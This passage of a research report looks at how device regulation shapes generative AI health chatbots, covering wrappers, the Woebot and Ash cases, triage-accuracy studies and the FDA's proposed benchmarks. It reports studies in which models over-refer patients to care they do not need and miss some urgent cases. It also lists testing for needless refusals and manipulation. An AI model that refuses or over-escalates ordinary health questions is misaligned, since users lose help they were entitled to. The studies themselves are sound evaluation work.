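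RecovryAI says that three physicians independently review each of more than 43,200 conversations, for a total of over 129,000 assessments. At one minute each, that would take about 2,150 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one physician. A computer could test every input to the fever app's formula in moments. RecovryAI is also preparing about 1,500 simulated conversations to test rare and complicated cases. In July 2026, the product was neither authorised nor on sale, and the company planned to submit a De Novo request later that year.

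RecovryAI is the best evidence that the rules don't force every developer to keep generative AI away from clinical judgements. Its assistant decides whether a patient's recovery looks normal, whereas UpDoc's LLM, according to UpDoc, only handles the conversation. But the product RecovryAI has applied to sell covers only one kind of surgery and refers problems to clinicians. Richard Watson, RecovryAI's chief science officer, says that using generative AI in a regulated clinical setting "requires a structured medical reasoning framework". Watson links regulation to a more structured design, but the company doesn't say how much of the structure is fixed code.

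RecovryAI also has commercial reasons to seek review. Its chief executive, Scott Walchek, argues that patient-facing clinical AI has no lasting basis for trust or reimbursement without FDA authorisation. A successful De Novo request would set special controls that rivals would have to meet.

Other companies want authorisation for generative tools that professionals would use. MedTech Dive mentions breakthrough designations for Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary, whose features interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and for Modella AI, whose tool analyses pathology images. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another for software that drafts radiology reports. A radiologist can correct a bad draft before it affects a patient, a safeguard that most consumer apps lack.

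### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was a therapy chatbot that the psychologist Alison Darcy launched in 2017. It guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy to help them notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Software interpreted what users typed. According to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Woebot*, every message the chatbot sent came from a bank of text approved in advance. In a booklet for healthcare providers, Woebot Health (2024) contrasted its "structured rule-based approach" with generative AI and said that the app had supported 1.5 million people.

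Woebot Health had a treatment for postpartum depression called WB001, which received breakthrough designation in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It also had non-prescription apps. A Digital Medicine Society case study includes the company's notice that the FDA hadn't evaluated, cleared or approved its apps for adults, adolescents and maternal health. The company announced research on LLMs in July 2023, but its 2024 booklet still presented the lack of generative AI as a selling point. In April 2025 it told users it would retire the app, and it did so on 30 June.

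In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that Darcy blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of getting FDA marketing authorisation. Both had been problems even before the company tried to add generative AI. LLMs then created another, because the FDA had offered no guidance on how to test products built on them. Darcy also told STAT that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (*Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). The company kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid the FDA.

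Woebot doesn't fit well with the idea that regulation rewards fixed designs. Its replies were about as constrained as a chatbot's can be, and Woebot Health still found authorisation too expensive. The company had sold the existing app for years without authorisation, so the FDA doesn't seem to have forced it off the market. More likely, the company had planned its business around an authorised treatment that it could no longer afford to pursue.

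Darcy's account may also be incomplete, since it is easier for a founder to blame a regulator than the product. New Atlas gives the difficulty of delivering effective care and handling safety as other possible reasons. *Woebot (2017–2025)*, a blog obituary, quotes STAT as saying that the new wave of conversational AI hastened Woebot's shutdown. This is second-hand but plausible, because by 2025 people could discuss almost anything with a general chatbot, and Woebot's approved messages may have seemed stiff by comparison. Its scripts could then have been a commercial disadvantage that its unregulated competitors didn't have.

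Another therapy chatbot, Yara AI, closed the same year for reasons other than device law. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes Yara's co-founder, Joe Braidwood, as saying that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis turns to it. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) adds that the company was short of money.

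### Why Ash left the UK

Reports that Ash left the UK over its device status are largely right. Aguilar (2026) wrote in January in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that Slingshot was withdrawing the app because of concerns that it broke the rules. He explained that products in the UK have little room to avoid device regulation by claiming to be for wellness.

Megan Coder, a board member of the Society for Digital Mental Health, attributed the withdrawal to "regulatory ambiguity", not a safety failure. In her slides, she says that Slingshot spent months talking to regulators first, and she quotes its chief executive telling users, "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". Neither Coder nor Aguilar reports that the MHRA, the British regulator, ruled that Ash was a device or ordered its removal. Slingshot seems to have left because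 of the risk that Ash was an unauthorised device.

The chief executive's complaint is only partly fair. *MHRA tackles risk classification for digital mental health tech* (McCarty, 2025) reported new guidance on when digital mental health products count as devices in the same month that Ash entered the UK market. A mental health chatbot can also get through device review. One Mind, which backs Limbic's maker, describes Limbic in *Limbic* (2026) as the only AI mental health chatbot approved as a "Class II medical device", but doesn't say which country's approval it means. According to Steptoe, the FDA hasn't authorised any AI device for mental health, so the approval is presumably British or European. But Slingshot had no clear way to sell a therapy-like chatbot as something other than a device.

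How to assess mental health AI was still uncertain in November 2026, ten months after the withdrawal. That month, MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a scheme in which regulators and developers will work out how to evaluate it. It said that some chatbots might be subject to device regulation and others might not.

Slingshot didn't replace Ash in the UK with a more scripted version, and many of its users switched to products without dedicated mental health safeguards, or to nothing. *Generic AI or Nothing* surveyed 393 British adults who had used a wellbeing app in the 90 days before its withdrawal in January 2026. Coder's slides identify the app as Ash. After losing it, 27% relied mainly on general-purpose AI, 26% had no support and 13% moved to professional care. Coder credits the figures to Slingshot, which has an interest in showing that losing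 Ash hurt people. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether users' health got worse, but it suggests that a strict rule for specialised chatbots can send some people to general ones.

Slingshot also blocked Ash in Illinois because of a state law on AI therapy (Fortune, 2025). A wrapper that satisfied the FDA wouldn't necessarily satisfy that law, which restricts who or what may provide therapy.

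### Other reasons to build a wrapper

A company that fears lawsuits has good reason to limit what its LLM can say. Steptoe counts a dozen product-liability cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms, now combined into one proceeding in San Francisco. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold the makers of generative devices responsible for their safety and performance. Providers would benefit from this, but they are right that a doctor can't inspect an LLM the way its developer can.

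Liability doesn't always give developers a reason to build a wrapper. Coder's slides suggest that the vendor of a general-purpose LLM often has some protection from liability if it doesn't market the model as a clinical tool. A company might therefore find it cheaper to disclaim medical uses than to make them safer. No court has settled how far that protection goes.

Even without regulation, developers would have reason to calculate doses with fixed code, because it is more reliable than an LLM. Purpose-built calculators greatly reduced LLMs' errors in medical calculations, and Amazon Pharmacy's rule-based system had fewer potential near misses than a model that wrote directions freely. These advantages should shrink as LLMs improve. If developers of regulated products still use formulas once LLMs are as reliable, regulation will become a more convincing explanation for that choice.

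A formula costs almost nothing to run, while a developer pays for each use of a supplier's LLM. Approved messages also cost money, because clinicians have to write, review and update them. Fixed code is therefore cheaper for calculations, but an LLM is often cheaper for conversation. UpDoc divides the work roughly this way.

UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, says a physician makes the treatment plan and directs the AI to carry it out. Doctors are unlikely to prescribe an app that ignores the maximum dose they set, so a company selling to them needs code that enforces that limit. The FDA wants much the same safeguard. UpDoc's design satisfies both doctors and the FDA, so it is impossible to tell from the product alone whose demands mattered more.

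### Wrappers where no regulator required them

Woebot's non-prescription apps are the clearest case of a tightly constrained chatbot on sale without FDA authorisation. The FDA's uncertainty about LLMs can't explain the original scripted design, because Darcy launched the app in 2017, before LLMs were good enough to be a realistic alternative. Darcy also gave clinical reasons for the design. Darcy's *In Healthcare, Structure and Science is All You Need* compared users' experience of rules-based and generative versions, and the company's booklet said that its clinical team kept every conversation rooted in evidence-based approaches. The hope of getting WB001 authorised wasn't the original reason for the scripts, but it may have encouraged Woebot Health to keep them after LLMs improved.

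ChatGPT Health's crisis banner is a partial wrapper, although the FDA hasn't reviewed the product. Lawsuits over suicides are a more obvious reason for the banner than the device rules. OpenAI also has ethical and commercial reasons not to leave a suicidal user without help.

These examples weaken the regulatory explanation but don't rule it out, because a company can also use a wrapper to stay outside the rules. Fixed code that stops the fever library from answering questions about doses keeps the library from becoming a device. What a wrapper does is therefore better evidence of the rules' influence than the fact that it exists. A crisis banner suggests concern about harm or lawsuits, while a filter that removes disease names from a wellness coach's replies suggests concern about the FDA.

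### The best evidence concerns where products are sold

The strongest evidence that device rules change developers' behaviour comes from products that companies sell in one country and withhold from another. Ash left the UK but remained available in most of the US. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported in January that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health in the US but was keeping it out of the UK and EU until it had dealt with additional compliance measures. Because the same product is treated differently across borders, many other explanations can be ruled out, such as a weak design or a shortage of money. But both companies responded by withholding the product, and neither is known to have built a more deterministic version for Europe.

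The evidence that the rules push developers toward wrappers is weaker: a plausible mechanism, one cleared American product, Watson's remark about structure and the opinions of lawyers. Darcy, Levy Friedman and Slingshot's chief executive complain mainly about cost or unclear requirements, and none of them reports a regulator demanding fixed outputs. Uncertainty could still lead developers to choose a wrapper, because a product that resembles an older device is less likely to run into surprises during review.

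Public cases are also a biased sample, because companies may never mention free-form features they drop before launch and have little reason to announce that they withdrew an FDA submission. Internal design records would be much better evidence, especially if they showed a company replacing an LLM with fixed code after meeting with the FDA.

RecovryAI may provide a natural test. If the FDA authorises its assistant, later developers of similar products will be able to cite a generative device as a predicate. If they soon move toward freer designs and unregulated apps show no matching change, that would suggest the lack of a predicate had kept developers from using such designs.

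## What do studies show about harm from scripted, wrapped and free-form health chatbots?

A deterministic wrapper helps users only if it prevents harm. Researchers have studied scripted software (which applies rules and shows prewritten text), free-form chatbots (which write their own answers) and wrapped LLMs. Most of these studies count wrong or unsafe advice, and very few look for injuries.

### Fixed code that got insulin doses wrong

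Dose calculators were failing long before LLMs arrived. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues, 2015) assessed all 46 English-language calculators of rapid-acting insulin found in the UK app stores in August 2013. Every app used simple arithmetic to work out the insulin needed for the carbohydrates in a planned meal, and most then added a correction for the user's current blood glucose.

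Even so, 31 of the 46 apps risked recommending an inappropriate dose. Some broke basic medical assumptions, for example by treating a blank blood glucose field as a reading of zero. In 17 apps, the dose on the screen didn't reliably change when the user changed a number. Forty-two apps didn't check that every number entered was plausible, and 27 calculated a dose even when a value was missing. Only one app had no faults by the researchers' criteria.

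The audit is now old, and it counted faults rather than injuries. In *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, a later survey of people with diabetes on social media, 120 respondents with type 1 diabetes said they used an app to calculate insulin doses, and 29 of them said they had received wrong results.

Regulated software has failed too. Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump system that people can control from a phone. In 2023 its maker, Insulet, corrected the Android app because the dose calculator ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first. In an example from FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App*, someone enters ".2" to request 0.2 units and the calculator reads it as 2 units, ten times the intended dose. Insulet had received two reports of adverse events related to the fault, according to its *Medical Device Correction* (2023).

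The app did show the dose on a confirmation screen before delivering it. The FDA warned in a recall record that users who missed the error there might get too much insulin. The fever app's confirmation screen has the same weakness. The FDA attributed the insulin app's fault to software design. In September 2025, according to another FDA record, Insulet warned iPhone users that magnifying a field while typing could enter a digit twice. A third record describes an iPhone version, with about 80,000 active users, that didn't recognise commas as decimal points.

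All three errors happened while users were entering numbers, before any dose calculation began. An LLM can also get numbers wrong, but replacing it with a keypad doesn't remove the risk. Deterministic code does fail the same way each time, however, so Insulet could reproduce the decimal error, correct it and send everyone the update.

### Symptom checkers vary too much to vouch for scripts

A rule-based symptom checker asks fixed questions, then suggests possible conditions or advises how urgently to seek care (triage). Researchers first compared these tools systematically in 2015. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, they used 45 written cases: 15 emergencies, 15 that needed an ordinary appointment and 15 that people could treat at home. Most later researchers copied the method.

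Scripted symptom checkers vary widely in accuracy, so knowing that a product follows a script is little help in judging its advice. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) puts the diagnostic accuracy of traditional symptom checkers at 20% to 40%. Some do much better at triage. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test on real cases that had been triaged wrongly and reported to the authorities. The symptom checker had an accuracy of 91% and a safety score of 94%. The same article cites a review in which symptom checkers, LLMs and laypeople all had moderate triage accuracy on average, but symptom checkers varied the most.

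There is little evidence from real use. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes only four studies, all of rule-based tools. In the Dutch study, researchers recruited 4,456 people but could assess safety for only 126. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that neither written cases nor patients who have already reached a clinic provide an adequate test. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and follow them at home when symptoms appear.

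### Tessa: a script with a generative addition

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa's developers had written its replies in advance. In May 2023 the charity took Tessa offline after users said it had advised them to cut calories and weigh themselves regularly, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, said it had added a generative question-and-answer feature to it.

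The case is a good reason to retest a product after such a change, because evidence about the scripted version no longer applied to what users were getting. It is weaker evidence about generative AI in general, because nobody published a count of harmful replies before and after the change, and one badly controlled addition doesn't show how a carefully wrapped LLM would behave.

### Woebot: a script against a wrapped LLM

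In a more careful comparison, Woebot Health, which later closed its scripted app, randomly assigned 160 adults to a rule-based or a generative version of the same mental health program for two weeks in October and November 2023 (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience*). Both versions helped users describe a problem, question negative thoughts and record things they were grateful for.

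In the generative version, a classifier first checked each message for signs that the user might harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the app offered a list of helplines and didn't send the message to the LLM. A second classifier redirected people who had gone off topic. The prompt included instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and the supplier's content filter checked both the prompt and the reply. Fixed code then checked the reply's format and looked for banned words before the user saw it.

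| Result | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly described the user's problem | 286 of 292 times (98%) | 178 of 258 times (69%) |
| Average satisfaction score | 23.5 | 24 |
| Average score for bond with the chatbot | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Serious or device-related adverse events | None | None |

The versions differed most in how well they understood users. Almost a third of the time, users of the rule-based version either said it had misread their problem or didn't confirm that it had got it right. Safety comparisons can easily miss this drawback of scripts, since someone who feels misunderstood may stop describing what is wrong.

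The researchers reviewed all 2,207 replies that the LLM wrote, and none gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. If the replies were independent, the true rate of such failures was probably below about one in 700. But the reviewers worked for the company, and their four rules didn't cover every possible problem. For example, when one user said only that they felt hungover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This broke none of the rules but would be a poor reply to someone with a drinking problem.

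The trial recorded no serious events among 81 people in two weeks, but it was too small to rule out rare harm. The true rate could still be nearly 4%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also excluded people with suicidal plans or a recent suicide attempt, who most need protection. The LLM, from the GPT-3 family, is now several generations old.

The trial also had no third group with an unwrapped LLM. It offers some reassurance that a wrapped LLM can replace a script in a narrow program, but it can't show which protections mattered, or whether any did. Campellone and colleagues suggest a "dismantling study" to measure the effect of each protection.

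### Therabot: an LLM with people watching

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, lets an LLM write therapy conversations more freely. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted it about as much as they would a mental health professional.

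That is encouraging evidence of benefit, but it doesn't show that an LLM can work safely without supervision. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. If so, the trial tested the chatbot and its human reviewers together. If staff instead read some messages only after participants had seen them, they had less protection, but still more than users of an unsupervised app.

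Therabot also directed users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. Everyone who used the chatbot had this safeguard, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The waiting list is also a weak comparison because it doesn't separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of having something to talk to every day.

### When the model knows the answer but the user doesn't get it

Some of the harm from a health chatbot may come from the conversation rather than from the model's medical knowledge. In a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, either with one of three LLMs or with whatever help they would normally use. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024), people with an LLM were no better than the others at choosing the right level of care and were worse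 at identifying relevant conditions.

Breda and colleagues cite a study in which LLM accuracy fell from about 95% when researchers gave the models the full cases to about 35% when laypeople talked to the models. Participants left out details and had trouble using the models' suggestions. The models are now old, and none of the participants were really ill. People with real symptoms might try harder, but they might also be frightened or in pain.

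Chatbots can reduce the first problem by asking better questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that laypeople may not know which facts matter, and the 130 users in its quantitative study preferred a chatbot that asked for more context. Breda and colleagues tested how the style of questioning affects accuracy by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version, the user led the conversation. Two versions asked questions from a standard medical history, and in the other two the LLM chose its questions.

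The researchers compared the chatbot's suggestions with the diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. Accuracy was about 28% higher when the chatbot conducted an interview than when the user led. The right condition was among the top five suggestions 77.5% of the time with standard questions and 72.1% with questions the LLM chose, a difference that could easily be chance. So the benefit seems to come from asking questions, and a fixed list isn't clearly better than letting the LLM choose them. However, the diagnoses were self-reported, and the researchers didn't measure whether better suggestions led to better decisions.

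The second problem, users misusing the answer, is harder to fix. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 what to do about feeling dizzy, with no other details. It told them to sit or lie down, listed many reasons to call 911, explained some common causes and only then asked questions. Most of this was sensible, but a dizzy person might struggle to find the next step.

A wrapper could show one instruction at a time, or hold back general advice until the user has answered the important questions. That would help with long and confusing answers, but people who are clearly told to go to hospital may still not go.

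### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the most widely reported test of a free-form product, ChatGPT Health. They gave it 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, and collected 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to cases that people could have monitored at home, though it never recommended an emergency department for these cases.

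Reassurance from family or friends made some answers less consistent. In cases where two levels of care were reasonable, the share of responses that changed rose from 3% to 13% with such remarks. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable.

The 52% figure comes from two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each described with and without test results, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also told the chatbot to choose one of four lettered answers, even if it would normally ask a question first.

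Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances. They changed the wording of the messages and the form of the answers but kept the medical facts the same. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage (recommending care that isn't urgent enough) changed considerably:

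| How the researchers asked | Emergency answers scored as under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original wording and lettered answers | 17% |
| A patient's wording, free-text answers | 50% |
| A patient's wording, lettered answers | 21% |

In every free-text "miss", the model advised getting care the same day, which the scoring system counted as too slow. Many of these answers depended on information the model didn't have. For diabetic ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get care that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. In a real conversation, the patient might reply with a reading, and the model could then change its advice.

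This makes the original finding less alarming, but it doesn't prove the product safe. The second study tested several companies' underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself. The models did badly on the symptom-only asthma case in every format. A doctor who reviewed some of the results disagreed with the official answer for asthma, so even experts may not agree on what counts as an error.

### Newer models still miss some urgent cases

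Tests of more recent models show lower rates of missed emergencies than the headline figure for ChatGPT Health, though they used different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. Some of the differences between models may be due to chance, but even the lowest rate, 8%, would be worrying in a product used by millions.

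Mental health emergencies gave similar results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). In all 23, the chatbot advised urgent assessment within 24 to 48 hours. It often identified that the person was getting much worse, but did not recommend immediate care because the person had no active suicidal intent or hadn't been violent. A trigger that detects only suicidal words might miss such people for the same reason.

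Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers across all levels of urgency, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. Each chatbot had received a long message containing all the relevant facts, so these errors came from the model rather than from details a user left out.

An LLM can score high accuracy and still send too many people to hospital. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six LLMs, but half its cases were emergencies. Software that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies. A useful test therefore has to report both needless referrals and missed emergencies.

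### Adding a safeguard to the same model

The fairest way to judge a safeguard is to test the same model with and without it. Hua and colleagues did this with 11 models, testing a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what the user should do. They used 269 messages that simulated a patient gradually revealing more information.

All 11 models became more accurate overall, but some individual risks rose while others fell. The table converts the published rates for four models into numbers of cases. Its last column counts cases where the chatbot advised seeing a professional but the patient could have managed at home, or the chatbot should first have asked for more information.

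| Model | Urgent cases missed, out of 51 | Needless or premature referrals, out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 without the instruction, 5 with it | 53 without, 70 with |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19 without, 13 with | 55 without, 84 with |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 without, 12 with | 76 without, 43 with |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 3 without, 10 with | 79 without, 73 with |

The safety instruction made GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout more cautious, so they missed fewer urgent cases but made more needless referrals. It had the opposite effect on the other two models. Chance could explain some of the changes in missed cases, which were small, but a developer can't assume that such an instruction will make every model safer. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 34% with it.

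An LLM can fail to follow an instruction, so an instruction isn't a deterministic wrapper. The same limitation applies to a larger experiment with real patients. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of a Google health app to chatbots that helped them prepare for a doctor's appointment. All the chatbots used the same LLM, but some had a minimal prompt while others had a detailed one that took users through a series of steps.

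The detailed prompt made the chatbot more useful. Doctors who didn't know which version they were reviewing rated 67% of its conversations as comprehensive, compared with 51% for the minimal prompt. Among users, 74% felt prepared for their visit with the detailed prompt, compared with 57% with the minimal one. Safety didn't clearly change. The doctors rated safety as good throughout in 94% of conversations with the detailed prompt and 96% with the minimal one. They reviewed only conversations that users had finished, so they may have missed some of the worst.

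The users' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors'. A chatbot can therefore satisfy users without giving them good advice, so a company can't substitute high user ratings for safety checks.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it safer either. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, ran simulated Japanese cases through GPT-4o mini at two temperature settings. In urgent cases, the share of runs that gave the most common answer rose from about 45% at the higher temperature to 92% at zero, but every answer at zero was not urgent enough. For a sudden, severe headache, the model usually recommended self-care.

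This is an extreme result from a small, older model. The model was also prompted to behave like a layperson and avoid treatment advice, which may have made its answers worse.

Stricter wrappers have had less realistic tests. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system in which LLMs choose among 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association and interpret the patient's answers at each branch. In simulated conversations, the right flowchart was among the system's top three choices 95% of the time, and the system followed the branches correctly 99% of the time. But following the branches correctly doesn't help a patient if the system starts with the wrong flowchart. The results also don't show how the same LLMs would have done without the flowcharts.

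Wu and colleagues made the clearest comparison involving fixed rules. They found that the option to withhold bad answers reduced the number that broke a rule, but they counted broken rules rather than both missed emergencies and needless referrals.

### Do restrictions drive people to other chatbots?

A restricted app could do harm indirectly if frustrated users left it for a chatbot with weaker safeguards. The best available figures come from the survey of people who lost access to the therapy chatbot Ash in the UK, which found that 27% then relied mainly on general-purpose AI. But Ash was built on an LLM, and its maker withdrew it altogether. The survey doesn't show how many people would have left if the company had kept the app available with stricter limits.

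Two trials weakly suggest that structure alone doesn't drive people away. In the Woebot trial, users of the rule-based version had slightly more sessions each than users of the generative version, but on slightly fewer days. In Google's appointment study, 42.5% of conversations with the detailed prompt ended before the user had finished, compared with 41.1% with the minimal prompt. However, trial participants have agreed to use the app they are given, while someone at home can switch to ChatGPT as soon as an app refuses to answer.

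Switching from a restricted health app to a general chatbot can harm or help the user, depending on what each would have said. General chatbots can give bad mental health advice. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites research in which widely used LLMs responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts. But if a restricted app won't discuss chest pain and a general chatbot correctly tells the user to call an ambulance, the user is better off switching. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow people after a refusal and record what they did next, including whether they got care.

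### What the evidence supports, and the missing trial

Comparisons of LLMs with purpose-built calculators favour fixed code for narrow calculations, provided the developer has tested the formula and how numbers are fed into it. The insulin apps show that fixed code can fail without this testing.

The case for strict rules is much weaker for open conversation. Scripts can misunderstand people, free-form models still miss some emergencies, and the same safety instruction can make one model more cautious and another less so. There is better evidence for having a chatbot ask users for missing facts than for giving it a general instruction to be safe. Fixed checks may be worthwhile for dangers that a programmer can define, but there is little evidence on how many emergencies they catch in real use or how many people without an emergency they interrupt.

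None of these trials randomly assigned patients to the same LLM with and without a deterministic wrapper and then counted injuries. If serious injuries are rare, such a trial would have to be very large. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from two serious injuries per 10,000 users to one, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. The five trials by Breda and colleagues had fewer than 14,000 participants combined.

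Near misses are more common than injuries, so researchers can compare near-miss rates using far fewer people. Amazon Pharmacy did this with its wrapped LLM, but it had staff to catch and record the mistakes. A consumer app would need another way to count them, since a parent who gives the wrong dose may never realize it.

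## Could regulators verify an LLM feature without requiring fixed outputs?

Few app developers could afford a trial large enough to count rare injuries, so regulators need other evidence that an LLM feature is safe. In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA described evidence it might accept. Developers would test the device on many cases, confirm the results in more realistic conditions and keep checking after sale. The wording of the outputs could vary at every stage.

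The FDA stresses that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and doesn't tell developers what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and formal policy could still be months or years away. The law firm notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its key guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, and the first PCCPs appeared as early as 2020. The first generative devices to get through review may set the standard in the same way.

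### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, from giving information that doesn't direct the user, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to recommending a specific action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

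Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples of where functions fall on the grid. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin are both high, although the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

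The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk. It would also look at how a realistic conversation develops. A parent might start by asking the fever app what counts as a fever and end by asking how much paracetamol to give, and by then the app is directing treatment.

A function's position doesn't depend on whether it uses an LLM. A function that calculates insulin doses would have the same position whether it used a formula or an LLM, so adding a deterministic wrapper wouldn't by itself reduce the evidence required. The wrapper could reduce it by changing what the product does, for example by blocking all questions about doses.

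*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The match is loose because the grid's first axis measures independence, not how often the device is wrong. An autonomous function that fails once in ten million uses could be safer than an advisory one that fails once in a hundred. The developer still has to find the failure rate by testing.

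Covington identifies three further gaps. The grid doesn't help a developer decide whether a function is a device, it doesn't set a level of evidence for each position, and the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patient-facing functions may count as riskier because patients are less able to spot a mistake. A paediatric nurse may well question a dose of 375 milligrams for a 12-kilogram child, but a parent probably won't. The law firm WSGR notes that the same applies among professionals, since a generalist may miss an error that a specialist would catch.

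### Why the FDA would test the finished device

The FDA compares its approach to the way doctors are assessed. Examiners test doctors on a sample of the cases they might meet, supervisors watch them at work, and checks continue throughout their careers. For a generative device, the equivalents would be *benchmarking* (large-scale testing without patients), *clinical confirmation* and monitoring after sale.

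The developer would have to test the device as users will receive it, and a foundation model's scores wouldn't be enough. WSGR explains that prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all change how a device performs. A high score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether the fever app asks which strength of syrup the parent has. The developer also can't assume that safeguards help, since Hua and colleagues found that the same safety instruction made some models miss urgent cases more often.

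### The ten benchmark elements

The paper lists ten elements for benchmarking, and the developer would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The last column applies each element to the fever app.

| Element | What testers would look for | Question for the fever app |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow, missed or needless escalation | Does it stop discussing doses if the child won't wake? |
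| Staying within scope | Manipulation, drift and needless refusals | Does it decline to prescribe antibiotics but still answer questions about fever? |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence | Does it ask whether "22" means pounds or kilograms? |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | Does it know when paracetamol is unsuitable? |
| Gathering information | Missing questions and hasty conclusions | Does it ask about earlier doses? |
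| Handling numbers | Dosing by weight, unit conversions and implausible values | Does it convert 22 pounds to 10 kilograms? |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy and pressure on the user | Can a tired parent follow the answer? |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | Does the dose stay the same when the parent rewords the question? |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent or literacy | Does it understand parents who write poorly? |
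| Agentic skills | Planning, tool errors and human approval of irreversible steps | Relevant only if the app can act, for example by ordering medicine |
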